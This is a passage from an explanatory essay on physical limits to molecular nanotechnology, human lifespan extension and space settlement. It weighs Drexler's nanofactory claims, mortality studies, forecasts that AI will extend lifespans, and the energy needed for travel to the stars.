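This route has produced many more working devices. In DNA origami, researchers choose the sequences of DNA strands so that the strands fold into a planned shape, such as a cube or a flask. titotal mentions a DNA device that targeted tumours in mice, and a chemical arm that picks up a molecule, moves it to another position and releases it. Changes in the acidity of the solution drive the arm. Other chemists have built "nanocars" with molecular wheels. These travel at up to about 300 nanometres an hour, so crossing the width of a finger would take years.

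Researchers can also design proteins that don't occur in nature, and AI has made this much easier. In 2022 a team led by David Baker at the University of Washington published designs for protein axles that sit inside protein rings, the mechanical parts of a motor. The parts fitted together as planned, but they had no power source, so only random thermal motion turned them.

Nobody has shown how to get from such devices to a diamond factory. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he doubts soft machines can lead to hard ones. As the earlier calculation shows, a protein arm is too floppy to place atoms across open space. An enzyme avoids this problem by enclosing the reacting molecules in a pocket that fits them, but each reaction would then need its own pocket. The surrounding water would also react with many of the tools proposed for diamond. Drexler has sketched the stages of a possible gradual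 route, in which each generation of machines makes slightly stiffer and drier ones. Designed proteins may be valuable in medicine and industry even if that route fails.

### What evolution did and didn't optimise

Cells show that molecular machines can build more molecular machines. A bacterium such as *E. coli* can copy itself in about 20 minutes in a rich broth that supplies ready-made building blocks, and in roughly an hour from just sugar, water and salts. It follows stored instructions, corrects many of its mistakes and survives the constant jostling of its parts.

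Evolution has also had billions of years to improve cells, which is a reason to doubt that designers could do much better. Cannell, who argued that the brain is near the limit of efficiency, thinks that cells as a whole are also close to thermodynamic limits and that designed nanomachines therefore could not be vastly more capable.

Cells come fairly close to the minimum possible energy use when they copy DNA. A cell uses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules to activate each letter it adds. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and erasing two bits at Landauer's limit takes about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The cell uses only about 30 times that, and it needs some margin to copy quickly and accurately. But Landauer's limit concerns only information, and cells are far below the separate limits on how strong, hot or powerful a machine can be.

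| Measure | Living things | Drexler's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Building steps per second | about 20 (ribosome) | over 1 million |
| Errors per step | 1 in 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ (copying DNA, after repair) | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Time to double | 20 minutes (*E. coli* in rich broth) | under 2.8 hours |
| Tensile strength | about 1 gigapascal (spider silk) | over 50 gigapascals |
| Power per cubic metre | 2 × 10⁵ watts (muscle) | over 10¹⁵ watts (electric motors) |
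| Switching time | 1 millisecond (nerve cell) | 0.1 nanoseconds |

Bacteria already double faster than Drexler's factories would. Designed machines would be useful mainly because they could make things that bacteria can't.

The claim about strength is the easiest to believe, because carbon nanotube bundles have already reached 80 gigapascals in the laboratory. Evolution never produced them, presumably because an organism has to grow its materials in water at moderate temperatures, through small changes that are each useful or at least harmless. The same constraints also limit the temperatures life can stand. The most heat-tolerant microbe known grows at up to 122°C, whereas diamond capped with hydrogen survives several hundred degrees in a vacuum. If the chemistry works without water, Smalley's list of materials that biology can't make also supports Drexler, because it shows how much evolution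 left unexplored.

Ordinary engineering has beaten biology on power without nanotechnology. Muscle delivers at most a few hundred watts per kilogram, while YASA's 12.7-kilogram motor peaks at 59,000. Solar cells convert sunlight several times as efficiently as plants do. But living things have other advantages. They grow themselves, and muscle repairs itself and runs on food.

Drexler's figure of 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre would be hard to sustain in a large block of motors because of the heat. One cubic centimetre packed with such motors would handle a billion watts, but the cooling system he proposes could remove only 100,000 watts from that volume. The motors would have to waste less than 0.01% of the power, fill only a small part of the space, or run far below their maximum. A single tiny motor can shed heat easily because it has much more surface area relative to its volume than a large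 block does.

Drexler's mechanical logic gates would switch about ten million times faster than nerve cells, but there is a similar catch. He claims that each switch would turn less than 10⁻²¹ joules into heat, which is below Landauer's limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit at room temperature. The gates must therefore avoid erasing information, like the reversible circuits that start-ups are now testing. His figure for a whole computer is more modest, at 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. That leaves enough energy for each instruction to erase about 35,000 bits, so it breaks no known law, but nobody has built one of these gates.

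*The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013) still bases its claim that fast factories are possible on computer models of stiff structures. The models give good reason to think that stiff machines could be stronger and faster than cells. They are much weaker evidence for error rates of one in 10¹⁵, because a rare reaction that a model leaves out could cause errors more often than that.

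### Nanotechnology still needs energy

A perfect nanofactory would still need power. At 56 megajoules per kilogram of product, a factory that made its own weight in 10,000 seconds would use 5.6 kilowatts for each kilogram of machinery. In a sunny place, the ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Solar cells at the 43% limit for silicon and perovskite would turn that into 86 watts, so each kilogram of factory would need about 65 square metres of them.

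The factory would need 67 kilowatt-hours of stored energy to run through a 12-hour night. Even a lithium-oxygen battery at the limit given in the earlier table would weigh 19 kilograms, many times as much as the factory. The factory could shut down at night instead, but then it would produce less or need more machinery to make the same amount.

Binder argues that nanotechnology can't avoid these energy and material requirements. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and the strength of those bonds limits how much it can hold, however precisely a machine places its atoms. The same bonds determine how much energy it takes to make the battery. Power lines similarly need enough metal to carry the current without losing too much energy as heat. Molecular machines that worked only where sunlight fell wouldn't need power lines, but they would still have to make solar cells thick enough to absorb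 the light. Binder treats that thickness as the remaining limit on how fast they could multiply.

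## Does physics set a maximum human lifespan?

Human bodies also depend on molecular machines, which begin to fail after some decades. Jeanne Calment of France had the longest recorded life, at 122 years. Radical life extension means healthy lives far longer than that. Willems suspects that biological humans may never overcome entropy, but he leaves open whether the obstacle is physics or technology.

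### Entropy and repair

The second law of thermodynamics, the rule behind the Carnot and Landauer limits, forbids a fall in entropy only in an isolated system. *How can aging be reversed?* points out that a person is an open system, which exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat at roughly 300 kelvin, which carries away 0.33 joules per kelvin of entropy every second.

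If all the DNA in a body turned into random letters, the body's entropy would rise by about 0.6 joules per kelvin, which is as much as it gets rid of in two seconds. About 5 trillion of the body's cells contain DNA, with 6 billion letters each and two bits per letter. That makes 6 × 10²² bits, and each bit adds k ln 2 of entropy.

Thermodynamics therefore allows plenty of repair. The hard part is finding the damage and having the machinery to fix it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The entropic view of aging*, describe ageing as growing disorder, but in their model the disorder takes over only when maintenance such as DNA repair weakens. They say it weakens because natural selection has little effect on what happens to people after they have had their children. *Principles of alternative gerontology* also rejects the view that the second law is the main cause of ageing, and treats ageing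 as a by-product of traits that evolved for other reasons.

Nelson and Masel (2017), in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, argue that ageing is unavoidable for a different reason. Mutations make some cells sluggish and cause others to multiply at the body's expense. Competition between cells removes the sluggish ones but lets the fast-multiplying ones spread as cancer, while without competition the sluggish ones accumulate. Mitteldorf (2017), in *In the press this week*, replies that mutations contribute little to ageing. He blames inflammation, insulin resistance and the shrinking of the thymus, an organ where immune cells mature. Even if Nelson and Masel are right, doctors who could recognise and replace both kinds of faulty cell would avoid this trade-off, because the argument applies to a body that relies on competition between its own cells.

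### Why curing diseases adds so few years

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. The doubling time is about eight years, according to Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience*. Starting from age 30,

death rate at age x = death rate at 30 × 2^((x − 30)/8).

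If doctors halved the death rate from every cause, a 68-year-old would have the death rate that 60-year-olds have now. The same eight-year shift would apply at every age, so people would live only about eight years longer.

The table shows the effects of larger changes. It starts from a yearly risk of death of one in 2,500 at age 30, close to the Swiss rate that Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues used in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026).

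| Change after age 30 | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| A quarter fewer deaths at every age (roughly cancer's share) | 91 |
| Half as many deaths at every age | 96 |
| Nine-tenths fewer deaths at every age | 114 |
| Risk doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 130 |
| Risk stays at its level at age 30 | about 1,760 |

Slowing ageing so that the risk of death takes twice as long to double would add more years of life than preventing nine in ten deaths. It would slow the rise in risk from every disease, while curing one disease leaves the risk from the others rising as fast as before.

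The last row is so different because the risk of death never rises with age. With a constant yearly risk of one in a thousand, people would live another 1,000 years on average, and half would die within 693 years. Efimov and colleagues calculate that if death rates stayed at their lowest level, which Swiss children reach at age 8, half the population would live more than 10,000 years. Accidents, violence and infections would still kill everyone eventually.

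### The slowdown in life expectancy

In 2024 the demographer Jay Olshansky and three colleagues concluded that radical life extension was implausible this century. They defined "radical" as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per calendar year, which is much milder than people living beyond 122. By the Gompertz calculation, a gain of 0.3 years per year requires death rates to fall by about 2.6% a year.

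They examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains had slowed markedly since 1990. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a report on the study from a non-profit that promotes longevity research, gives the main figures. On average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these places are expected to reach 100. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates 9.5% lower at every age, close to the 8% that the Gompertz calculation gives. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would require rates 20.3% lower.

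Other forecasts also show a slowdown. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth from 1900 to 1938. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* predicts gains 37% to 52% smaller for people born from 1939 to 2000. Even if death rates fell twice as much as expected, the gain would rise only to 0.32 years. Much of the earlier improvement came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, and few people now die at those ages.

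*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It finds that life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. It also notes that many people in the 1960s thought progress was over, just before better prevention and treatment of heart disease produced large gains.

These studies measure what medicine has achieved so far, almost none of it by slowing ageing. Olshansky and his colleagues write that their limits "are not brick walls for longevity". Aubrey de Grey, who leads a foundation for research on reversing ageing, accepts their data but objects that they give no reason for calling medical breakthroughs implausible. He is right that we can learn little about what such treatments could do from a trend that predates them.

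### How long can an untreated body last?

Pyrkov and colleagues looked for a limit to lifespan in the body itself. They combined ordinary blood counts into one number that tracks the risk of death and measured how long that number took to return to normal after a disturbance. A Russian laboratory company had tested 1,082 people 10 to 20 times each over about three years, and the researchers analysed the 407 who were over 40 and showed no sign of frailty.

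Recovery took about two weeks at age 40 and over eight weeks at 90. The recovery rate (one divided by the recovery time) fell roughly in a straight line with age. Extending that line gives an estimated rate of zero between the ages of 120 and 150, when a body could not recover from even a minor upset. Step counts from wearable devices gave a similar range.

The estimate extends the line at least 30 years past the oldest participants, and small changes in the data would change the result a lot. Recovery times of two weeks at age 40 and eight weeks at age 90 would put the limit at 107, an age that many people have already passed. Recovery times of three and six weeks at those ages, a range the paper also mentions, would put it at 140.

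Pyrkov and colleagues call this a "fundamental or absolute limit of human lifespan", but they mean a limit for people who have had no treatment for ageing. They argue that treating diseases one by one would not raise it much, but say they know of no law of nature that rules out treating ageing itself.

Demographers have looked for a limit in death records of the very old. In 2018 Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues examined 3,836 deaths of Italians over 105 and reported that death rates stopped rising at those ages. Saul Newman objected that a few wrong ages could create the same pattern. If records list some 95-year-olds as 107, their lower death rate lowers the average. Wachter (2018), a member of Barbi's team, replied in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* that this would take implausibly many errors, and that researchers had collected birth certificates for people over 110. Gavrilov and Gavrilova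 (2019) remained sceptical of all death rates above 105 in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, because records of such ages are often wrong.

Whether death rates level off or keep rising at extreme ages matters less for the record age than it seems to. By one estimate, which *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* describes as contested, half of all people over 110 die each year. At that rate, about one in 4,000 people who reach 110 would live to 122, and one in a million would live to 130. There would be no fixed limit, but hardly anyone would live past 130, and even fewer would if death rates kept rising. *Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) finds that a constant risk after 108 fits Italian and French data well, and that a hard limit below 130 is implausible.

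Blagosklonny (2021) adds in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that the very old often die of undiagnosed and untreated diseases. If so, the record partly reflects how little medical care centenarians get. All these figures describe people whose aging was not treated, so they don't show how far a treatment for aging could extend life.

### Mutations in cells that last a lifetime

Efimov and colleagues tried to calculate how long people could live if medicine removed every cause of ageing except mutations. Most neurons and heart muscle cells last for life, and random changes build up in their DNA. The team estimates from the DNA of single cells that a neuron gains about 24 mutations a year and that roughly one mutation in 10,000 kills the cell. About 0.24% of neurons would therefore die each year.

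In the model, a typical brain fails after 198 years, when it has lost about 38% of its neurons, and a typical heart fails after 212. The liver replaces its dead cells and would last more than 37,000 years. Adding the other risks that a 30-year-old faces today gives a median lifespan of 156 years. This figure could be from 146 to 194, depending on whether a person's organs tend to fail together.

The estimate is less certain than that range suggests, because it depends on how often a mutation kills a cell. The team's central value for this is near the top of the plausible range, so the true limit could be much higher. Neuron counts also suggest a higher limit. In 1997, Danish researchers found about 10% fewer neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at age 90 than at age 20, while the model's death rate would give a loss of 16%. The lowest death rate within the team's margin of error,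 0.15% a year, matches the count and would raise the typical age of brain failure to about 316.

The model excludes cell replacement and anything that slows mutation, so this is not an upper bound for every possible treatment, despite the paper's title. Mutation rates vary widely between species. In gut tissue, *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* reports 47 single-letter changes a year in humans and 796 in mice. Evolution has evidently produced a rate about 17 times lower in humans than in mice, and an even lower rate may be possible.

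### Slow ageing in other animals

Some species age extremely slowly or not at all, according to *Evolution favours aging in populations with assortative mating*. Naked mole-rats are about the size of mice but can live more than 35 years, and their death rate hardly rises with age. Researchers have estimated that one bowhead whale was about 200 years old. Most of the neurons in its large mammalian brain had presumably worked for two centuries. This is good evidence that physics allows a brain to last that long, although it doesn't show how to make a human brain do so.

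Researchers can also slow ageing in the laboratory. Changing a single gene can nearly double a worm's life, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* recounts. Rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems, typically lengthens mice's lives by 10% to 25%. Mice without a working receptor for growth hormone can live even longer, and one lived to a week short of five years, about twice the usual lifespan.

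These results may not carry over to people. In two American experiments, researchers fed monkeys about 30% less than usual for decades, and the monkeys lived longer in only one of them. Some people in Ecuador have the same defect in the growth hormone receptor as the long-lived mice. They rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they don't live unusually long.

Partial reprogramming is meant to reverse ageing, not just slow it. Chemical marks on DNA control which genes are active in a cell, and the pattern of marks drifts with age. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi used four genes to turn adult mouse cells into cells like those of an early embryo, which also reset the marks. Switching such genes on briefly can reset some of the marks without changing the cell's type. Leaving them on too long can cause tumours.

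In 2024 researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio reported giving three of the genes to mice that were already 124 weeks old. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with about 9 for untreated mice. This doubled their remaining lifespan but increased their total lifespan by only 7%. The method also leaves mutations in place. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that anyone could strike the right balance in every cell of a body at once.

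The first human trial of the method is small, limited to the eye, and mainly tests safety. In January 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, to test the same three genes in people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. Success would show that doctors can partly rejuvenate one tissue in humans, which is far from extending a person's life.

Drug trials have not got much further. In a 48-week trial of low-dose rapamycin published in 2025, the drug did not reduce abdominal fat, the trial's main outcome, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle. As of late 2026, no completed trial has shown that slowing ageing makes people live longer, partly because such trials take many years.

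### Replacing brain tissue without losing the person

The brain is the hardest organ to renew because surgeons can't transplant it, as they can a heart or a liver, without replacing the patient. Efimov and colleagues think that replacing neurons may be the only practical way to live past 150, even if medicine solved every other problem.

At the estimated rate of neuron death, a cortex with 16 billion neurons would need about 107,000 new ones a day. Supplying the cells might be easier than restoring the lost connections, which new neurons would not have. Each neuron has thousands of connections, and much of what a person knows depends on which neurons connect to which.

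The neuroscientist Jean Hébert has proposed replacing the cortex piece by piece with young tissue, slowly enough for neighbouring areas to take over each piece's work before surgeons remove it. Slow-growing brain tumours give some support to the idea. They sometimes destroy an area that normally handles speech, yet the patient keeps talking because other areas have gradually taken over. In 2022 researchers at Stanford transplanted human neurons into newborn rats, where the neurons matured and responded when the rats' whiskers moved. But nobody has shown that an adult could keep decades of memories while doctors replaced most of the cortex.

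Repairing the old neurons would avoid this problem. Their original DNA sequence can be recovered, although Efimov and colleagues describe mutations as a pure loss of information. Different neurons usually have different mutations, so comparing a few dozen cells would reveal the correct letter almost everywhere. The hard part is getting the corrections into billions of living cells without damaging them. Lost connections between neurons can't be recovered by comparison, because each brain's pattern of connections exists only once. A treatment given after the neurons had died could therefore restore a working brain but not the memories stored in the lost connections.

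Whether someone survives gradual replacement is partly a philosophical question. Slow replacement might preserve the person if survival requires only that their memories and character continue, but it would not if survival requires the same living cells. Requiring the same matter is probably too strict, since neurons already replace most of their proteins within weeks or months.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil plans to go much further and have an AI re-create his dead father from DNA, documents and other people's memories, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter. He concedes that one could argue the result would not be his father. The same objection applies to uploading, which means running a copy of a brain on a computer. If the original person could go on living beside the copy, making the copy hardly seems to save that person's life.

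### Forecasts of life extension by AI

Some people expect AI to solve these problems soon. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His forecast includes a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years, which he calls "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century.

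The comparison is weak, since much of that rise came from preventing deaths early in life. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would need different treatments. He also says cancer deaths have been falling by about 2% a year. If all death rates fell that fast for a century, they would be 87% lower, and by the Gompertz calculation people would live about 23 years longer. A compressed century of that kind of progress would not get them to 150.

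To raise the median age at death in the earlier table from 88 to 150, medicine would have to either cut death rates more than 200-fold at every age or slow ageing after 30 so that the risk of death doubled every 20 years instead of every 8. Amodei's forecast depends on slowing ageing, and past gains in life expectancy provide almost no evidence for that route.

He has better evidence from animals. He points out that some turtles live 200 years and that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. If the drugs worked as well in people, they would raise a human lifespan of 88 years to between 110 and 132. That would be an enormous achievement but still fall short of his forecast.

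Amodei accepts that experiments on living things take time, and is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year. He thinks the most important need may be reliable markers of ageing, which would let researchers judge a treatment without waiting for people to die. Even with such markers, nobody could confirm within ten years that people taking a drug would live to 150. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that both agree this would take a breakthrough in treating ageing. Austad still expects one, while Olshansky is more doubtful.

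Amodei also suggests that people who live to 150 may reach "escape velocity", although he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. At that point, medicine would add at least one year to people's remaining lives every year. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004), an early advocate, argued against experts who expected lifespan to increase by perhaps 30% at most. He pointed out that someone who gained 25 years from the first treatments might live long enough to receive better ones. His argument holds if the better treatments arrive in time, but each generation of them would have to repair kinds of damage that nobody had previously lived long enough to suffer.

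Under the Gompertz law, a person's risk of death grows by about 9% a year. To keep that risk constant, new treatments would have to cut death rates at every age by roughly 8% a year, for every major cause of death, and continue doing so indefinitely. That is four times as fast as the fall in cancer deaths that Amodei cites.

Kurzweil said in 2024 that diligent people would reach longevity escape velocity by 2029. Asked whether anyone in his audience would live to 500, he answered "Absolutely". According to the chapter about him, he predicted in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of 40, which does not seem to have happened. Some of his forecasts about computers were accurate, including that one would beat the best human chess players by 2000. But trials of ageing treatments have to follow people as they age, so they take much longer than testing a chess program,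 which can play millions of games in a day.

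## What does physics allow in space settlement?

Even someone who lived for 1,000 years could not reach another star in a spacecraft like today's. At the speed of New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, the trip to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would take roughly 100,000 years. Proxima is about 100 million times as far away as the Moon, so conclusions about settling the Moon may not apply to settling other stars.

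### Orbit and the Moon

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second. Gravity and air resistance take away roughly 1.6 kilometres per second on the way up, so a rocket needs enough propellant for 9.4. With hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust averages about 4.4 kilometres per second, Tsiolkovsky's equation gives a mass ratio (starting mass divided by final mass) of e^(9.4/4.4), or 8.5. Propellant therefore makes up 88% of the rocket at lift-off, and the engines, tanks and cargo make up the other 12%. If the engines and tanks take 8%, making them a tenth heavier reduces the cargo by a fifth. Rockets drop empty stages on the way up to avoid carrying their weight into orbit.

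Most of the price of a launch pays for building, preparing and operating the hardware, not for the propellant the equation requires. Every rocket that has put cargo into orbit so far has lost or discarded part of itself. A kilogram in low orbit has about 32 megajoules more energy than it had on the ground, roughly what a litre of petrol releases. That much electricity would cost about a dollar, but customers pay thousands of dollars per kilogram for a launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9. If a flight of SpaceX's larger rocket, Starship, burned $1 million of methane and oxygen and carried 100 tonnes, the propellant would cost $10 per kilogram of cargo.

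SpaceX wants Starship to be the first exception, and had spent more than $15 billion on it by May 2026 (The Spokesman-Review, *SpaceX's upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas*, 2026). The rocket first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. It released 26 working satellites even though one of the upper stage's six engines had stopped early (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the upper stage in its mechanical arms after 14 orbits. But a low-fuel alarm cut short the booster's return, and SpaceX lost it in the Gulf of Mexico (IBTimes UK, *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*).

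SpaceX had already caught three boosters, and it has flown some of them again, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026). As of mid-November 2026, it had not reflown an upper stage or recovered both stages from one flight. Elon Musk, who runs the company, hopes for full and rapid reuse in 2027. The savings would depend on how much inspection and repair is needed between flights. The Space Shuttle's orbiters flew many times, but the programme cost an average of more than a billion dollars per flight.

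Landing on the Moon from low Earth orbit requires another change in speed of about 5.9 kilometres per second. Starship's methane engines have an exhaust speed of about 3.7 kilometres per second in a vacuum, so the ship must leave orbit with about five times the mass it lands with. It reaches orbit with nearly empty tanks, so tankers have to refill it there. SpaceX has not yet transferred supercold propellant between ships in orbit, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). Refilling in orbit is an engineering problem, and no physical limit rules out a base on the Moon.

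### Living elsewhere in the solar system

The best-known critics of space settlement are the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, who wrote the 2023 book *A City on Mars*. They think the practical problems will likely take centuries to solve, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book. Some of those problems have physical causes, but physics also allows ways around them.

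Physics allows settlers to shield themselves from radiation on Mars, but they would have to dig and live underground. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts a day on the surface, roughly 100 times the natural background on Earth. Any material absorbs cosmic rays if there is enough of it. Earth's atmosphere puts about 10 tonnes of air above each square metre of ground, and about six metres of loose soil would have the same mass. According to Energy Skeptic's *Colonization of Mars & The Moon*, the Weinersmiths also expect settlers to use dirt, perhaps a few metres of it.

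Gravity on the surface of Mars is 38% of Earth's, and no design can change that. A rotating space station could provide full Earth gravity. A steel ring one mile across would have to turn about once a minute, and its own weight would stress the rim to about a quarter of what ordinary structural steel can bear. The National Space Society, which promotes settlement, concedes in its reply to the book that it has not yet made a convincing case to the public. It hopes engineers will now demonstrate ways to build mile-sized structures.

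Whether people need full gravity is a biological question. Space Settlement Progress' *Homing in on the Gravity Prescription* notes that nobody has rigorously tested a mammal's full reproductive cycle in lunar or Martian levels of gravity. In Scientific American's *Can We Even Have Babies in Space?*, Zach Weinersmith ranks this first among the obstacles and says it would be massively unethical to start a settlement without knowing the answer. Experiments with mice in a rotating laboratory could provide part of the answer within a few years. Even the most capable researchers would need about the length of a childhood to find out whether children grow up healthy on Mars.

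Energy is easier. Mars receives 43% as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, so settlers there would need larger solar farms than on Earth. On most of the Moon, each night lasts two weeks. Supplying one kilowatt through the night takes about 350 kilowatt-hours of stored energy, which would require 700 kilograms of today's best lithium cells. Nuclear reactors would avoid both problems.

Closed life support may be the hardest system to build. In the 1990s eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a 3.14-acre greenhouse complex in Arizona. In *Answers to Every Question You've Ever Wondered About Space Settlement*, a summary of their book for Next Big Idea Club, the Weinersmiths write that the crew were starving by the end and that outsiders had to pump in oxygen. They estimate that a million people would need a greenhouse the size of Singapore. At Biosphere 2's area per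 person, a million people would need about 1,600 square kilometres, twice the size of Singapore.

Physics would allow a much smaller sealed ecosystem. A person eats about 10 megajoules of food a day, an average of 120 watts. If crops reached the 5% limit for photosynthesis, 12 square metres of them in a sunny place on Earth would feed one person. Biosphere 2 had about 1,600 square metres per person. Real crops also make stalks and roots, so nobody will reach 12, but the area could still be far smaller than Biosphere 2's. Researchers lack the knowledge to keep a small sealed ecosystem stable for decades.

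Advocates of settlement do not deny that much work remains, as Foust notes in his review of *A City on Mars*. Skran (2024) even welcomes the book in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, arguing that great social movements are first ignored, then mocked, then fought, and finally win. But failed movements also have opponents, so this argument does not make up for the missing biological evidence. A better argument for settlement is that nearly all of the solar system's sunlight and metal lies beyond the Earth. However, machines could use those resources without air, food or children, so this argument supports industry in space but does not yet justify building cities there.

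### The energy of a trip to the stars

At a tenth of the speed of light, a spacecraft would reach Proxima in about 42 years, but a chemical rocket cannot go that fast. A tenth of light speed is 30,000 kilometres per second, or about 6,800 times the exhaust speed of hydrogen and oxygen, so the rocket's starting mass would have to be e^6,800 times its final mass. That number has almost 3,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the visible universe has about 80. Extra stages would not help, because dropping empty tanks does not reduce the ratio of propellant needed.

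The energy itself is less absurd. One kilogram at a tenth of light speed carries

½ × 1 kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules,

which is 125 million kilowatt-hours. A ship of 1,000 tonnes, a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station, would carry 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, places the Earth at about 0.72 on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of the power a civilisation uses. That corresponds to 16 trillion watts, or 5 × 10²⁰ joules a year. Even a perfectly efficient launch would therefore take most of a year's energy for the whole world.

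Fusion fuel provides a much faster exhaust than chemical fuel. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that the exhaust could reach 8.4% of the speed of light if nearly all the energy went into it. At that exhaust speed, a ship would have to start out 3.3 times as heavy as it ends up to reach a tenth of light speed, and 11 times as heavy (3.3 × 3.3) if it also had to stop. Nobody has built a fusion rocket, but Project Daedalus, a British design study of the 1970s, aimed for 12% of light speed without stopping.

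A light sail carries no fuel because it is a mirror pushed by light. A one-gigawatt beam exerts only about 6.7 newtons, enough to hold up about 700 grams on Earth. Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded project, proposed using ground-based lasers to push tiny sails to 20% of light speed. A 100-gigawatt beam would bring a two-gram craft, sail included, to that speed in three minutes, over a distance of about 5.4 million kilometres. To keep the beam on a four-metre-wide sail over that distance, the laser array would have to be a few kilometres across. The light on the sail would be about six million times as intense as sunlight on Earth, so if the sail absorbed even a thousandth of it, the sail would reach nearly 3,000 kelvin.

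Sails are inefficient for slow, heavy craft. On average, the share of the beam's energy that becomes kinetic energy is roughly the final speed divided by the speed of light. Pushing the 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of light speed would take nearly as much energy as the world now uses in a decade.

Stopping a sail is also hard, because there is no laser at the other end. At 20% of light speed, a probe would cross the distance from the Earth to the Sun in 42 minutes. One proposal is to slow the probe with a magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire whose field drags against the thin gas around stars. Otherwise the probe has to carry a rocket and fuel.

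Dust is more dangerous to faster probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a sturdy probe could survive an impact with the energy of a hand grenade, about 800,000 joules. A grain one-tenth of a millimetre wide carries that much energy at a tenth of light speed, as does a grain a hundredth of a millimetre wide at 99% of light speed.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's probes

Armstrong and Sandberg set out to show that humanity could send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy using only the resources of the solar system. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task that people can perform.

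Epoch AI says the scheme shows that humanity could launch such a project "within decades", but that covers only building the equipment once the technology exists. Armstrong and Sandberg allow "the next few millennia" for inventing self-replicating machines and AI.

The first component is the replicator, the part that arrives and copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it weighs 30 grams, including its AI and arms. They draw an analogy with nature, where a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree, which makes more acorns. But an acorn needs soil, air and water, and oaks don't make computer chips or rockets. A 1980 design based on more ordinary engineering weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to copy itself. A 30-gram replicator would probably depend on molecular manufacturing, which nobody has achieved.

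The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and generators around the Sun, which robots would build by taking Mercury apart and using half of its material. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use a tenth of the energy to launch material into space, and need five years to turn each batch into new collectors. By these figures, each square kilometre of collectors could power the launch of enough material for about 670 more in five years, so roughly six rounds would use up the planet. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and the robots remove most of the planet in the last four.

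The schedule for dismantling Mercury depends on mines, factories and launchers multiplying as fast as the energy supply. In the final four years, the machines would have to move material nearly a billion times as fast as people now extract it on Earth. Heat is a more basic problem. If only a tenth of the energy used to lift the material became heat at the surface, Mercury would have to radiate about 19 megawatts per square metre, which requires a temperature of 4,300 kelvin, far above the melting point of rock. With the same losses, keeping the surface below 1,000 kelvin would make the work take more than 1,000 years, unless the machines could get rid of the heat elsewhere. That delay would matter a great deal for forecasts about the first decades after AGI, though hardly at all for colonising galaxies.

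The third component is a fixed launcher, so that the probes carry fuel only for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest an electromagnetic gun and assume that half of its energy reaches the probe. They do not work out the gun's length, but to accelerate a probe to half the speed of light at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, the barrel would have to be almost as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. They mention beams of light or particles as alternatives that need no barrel.

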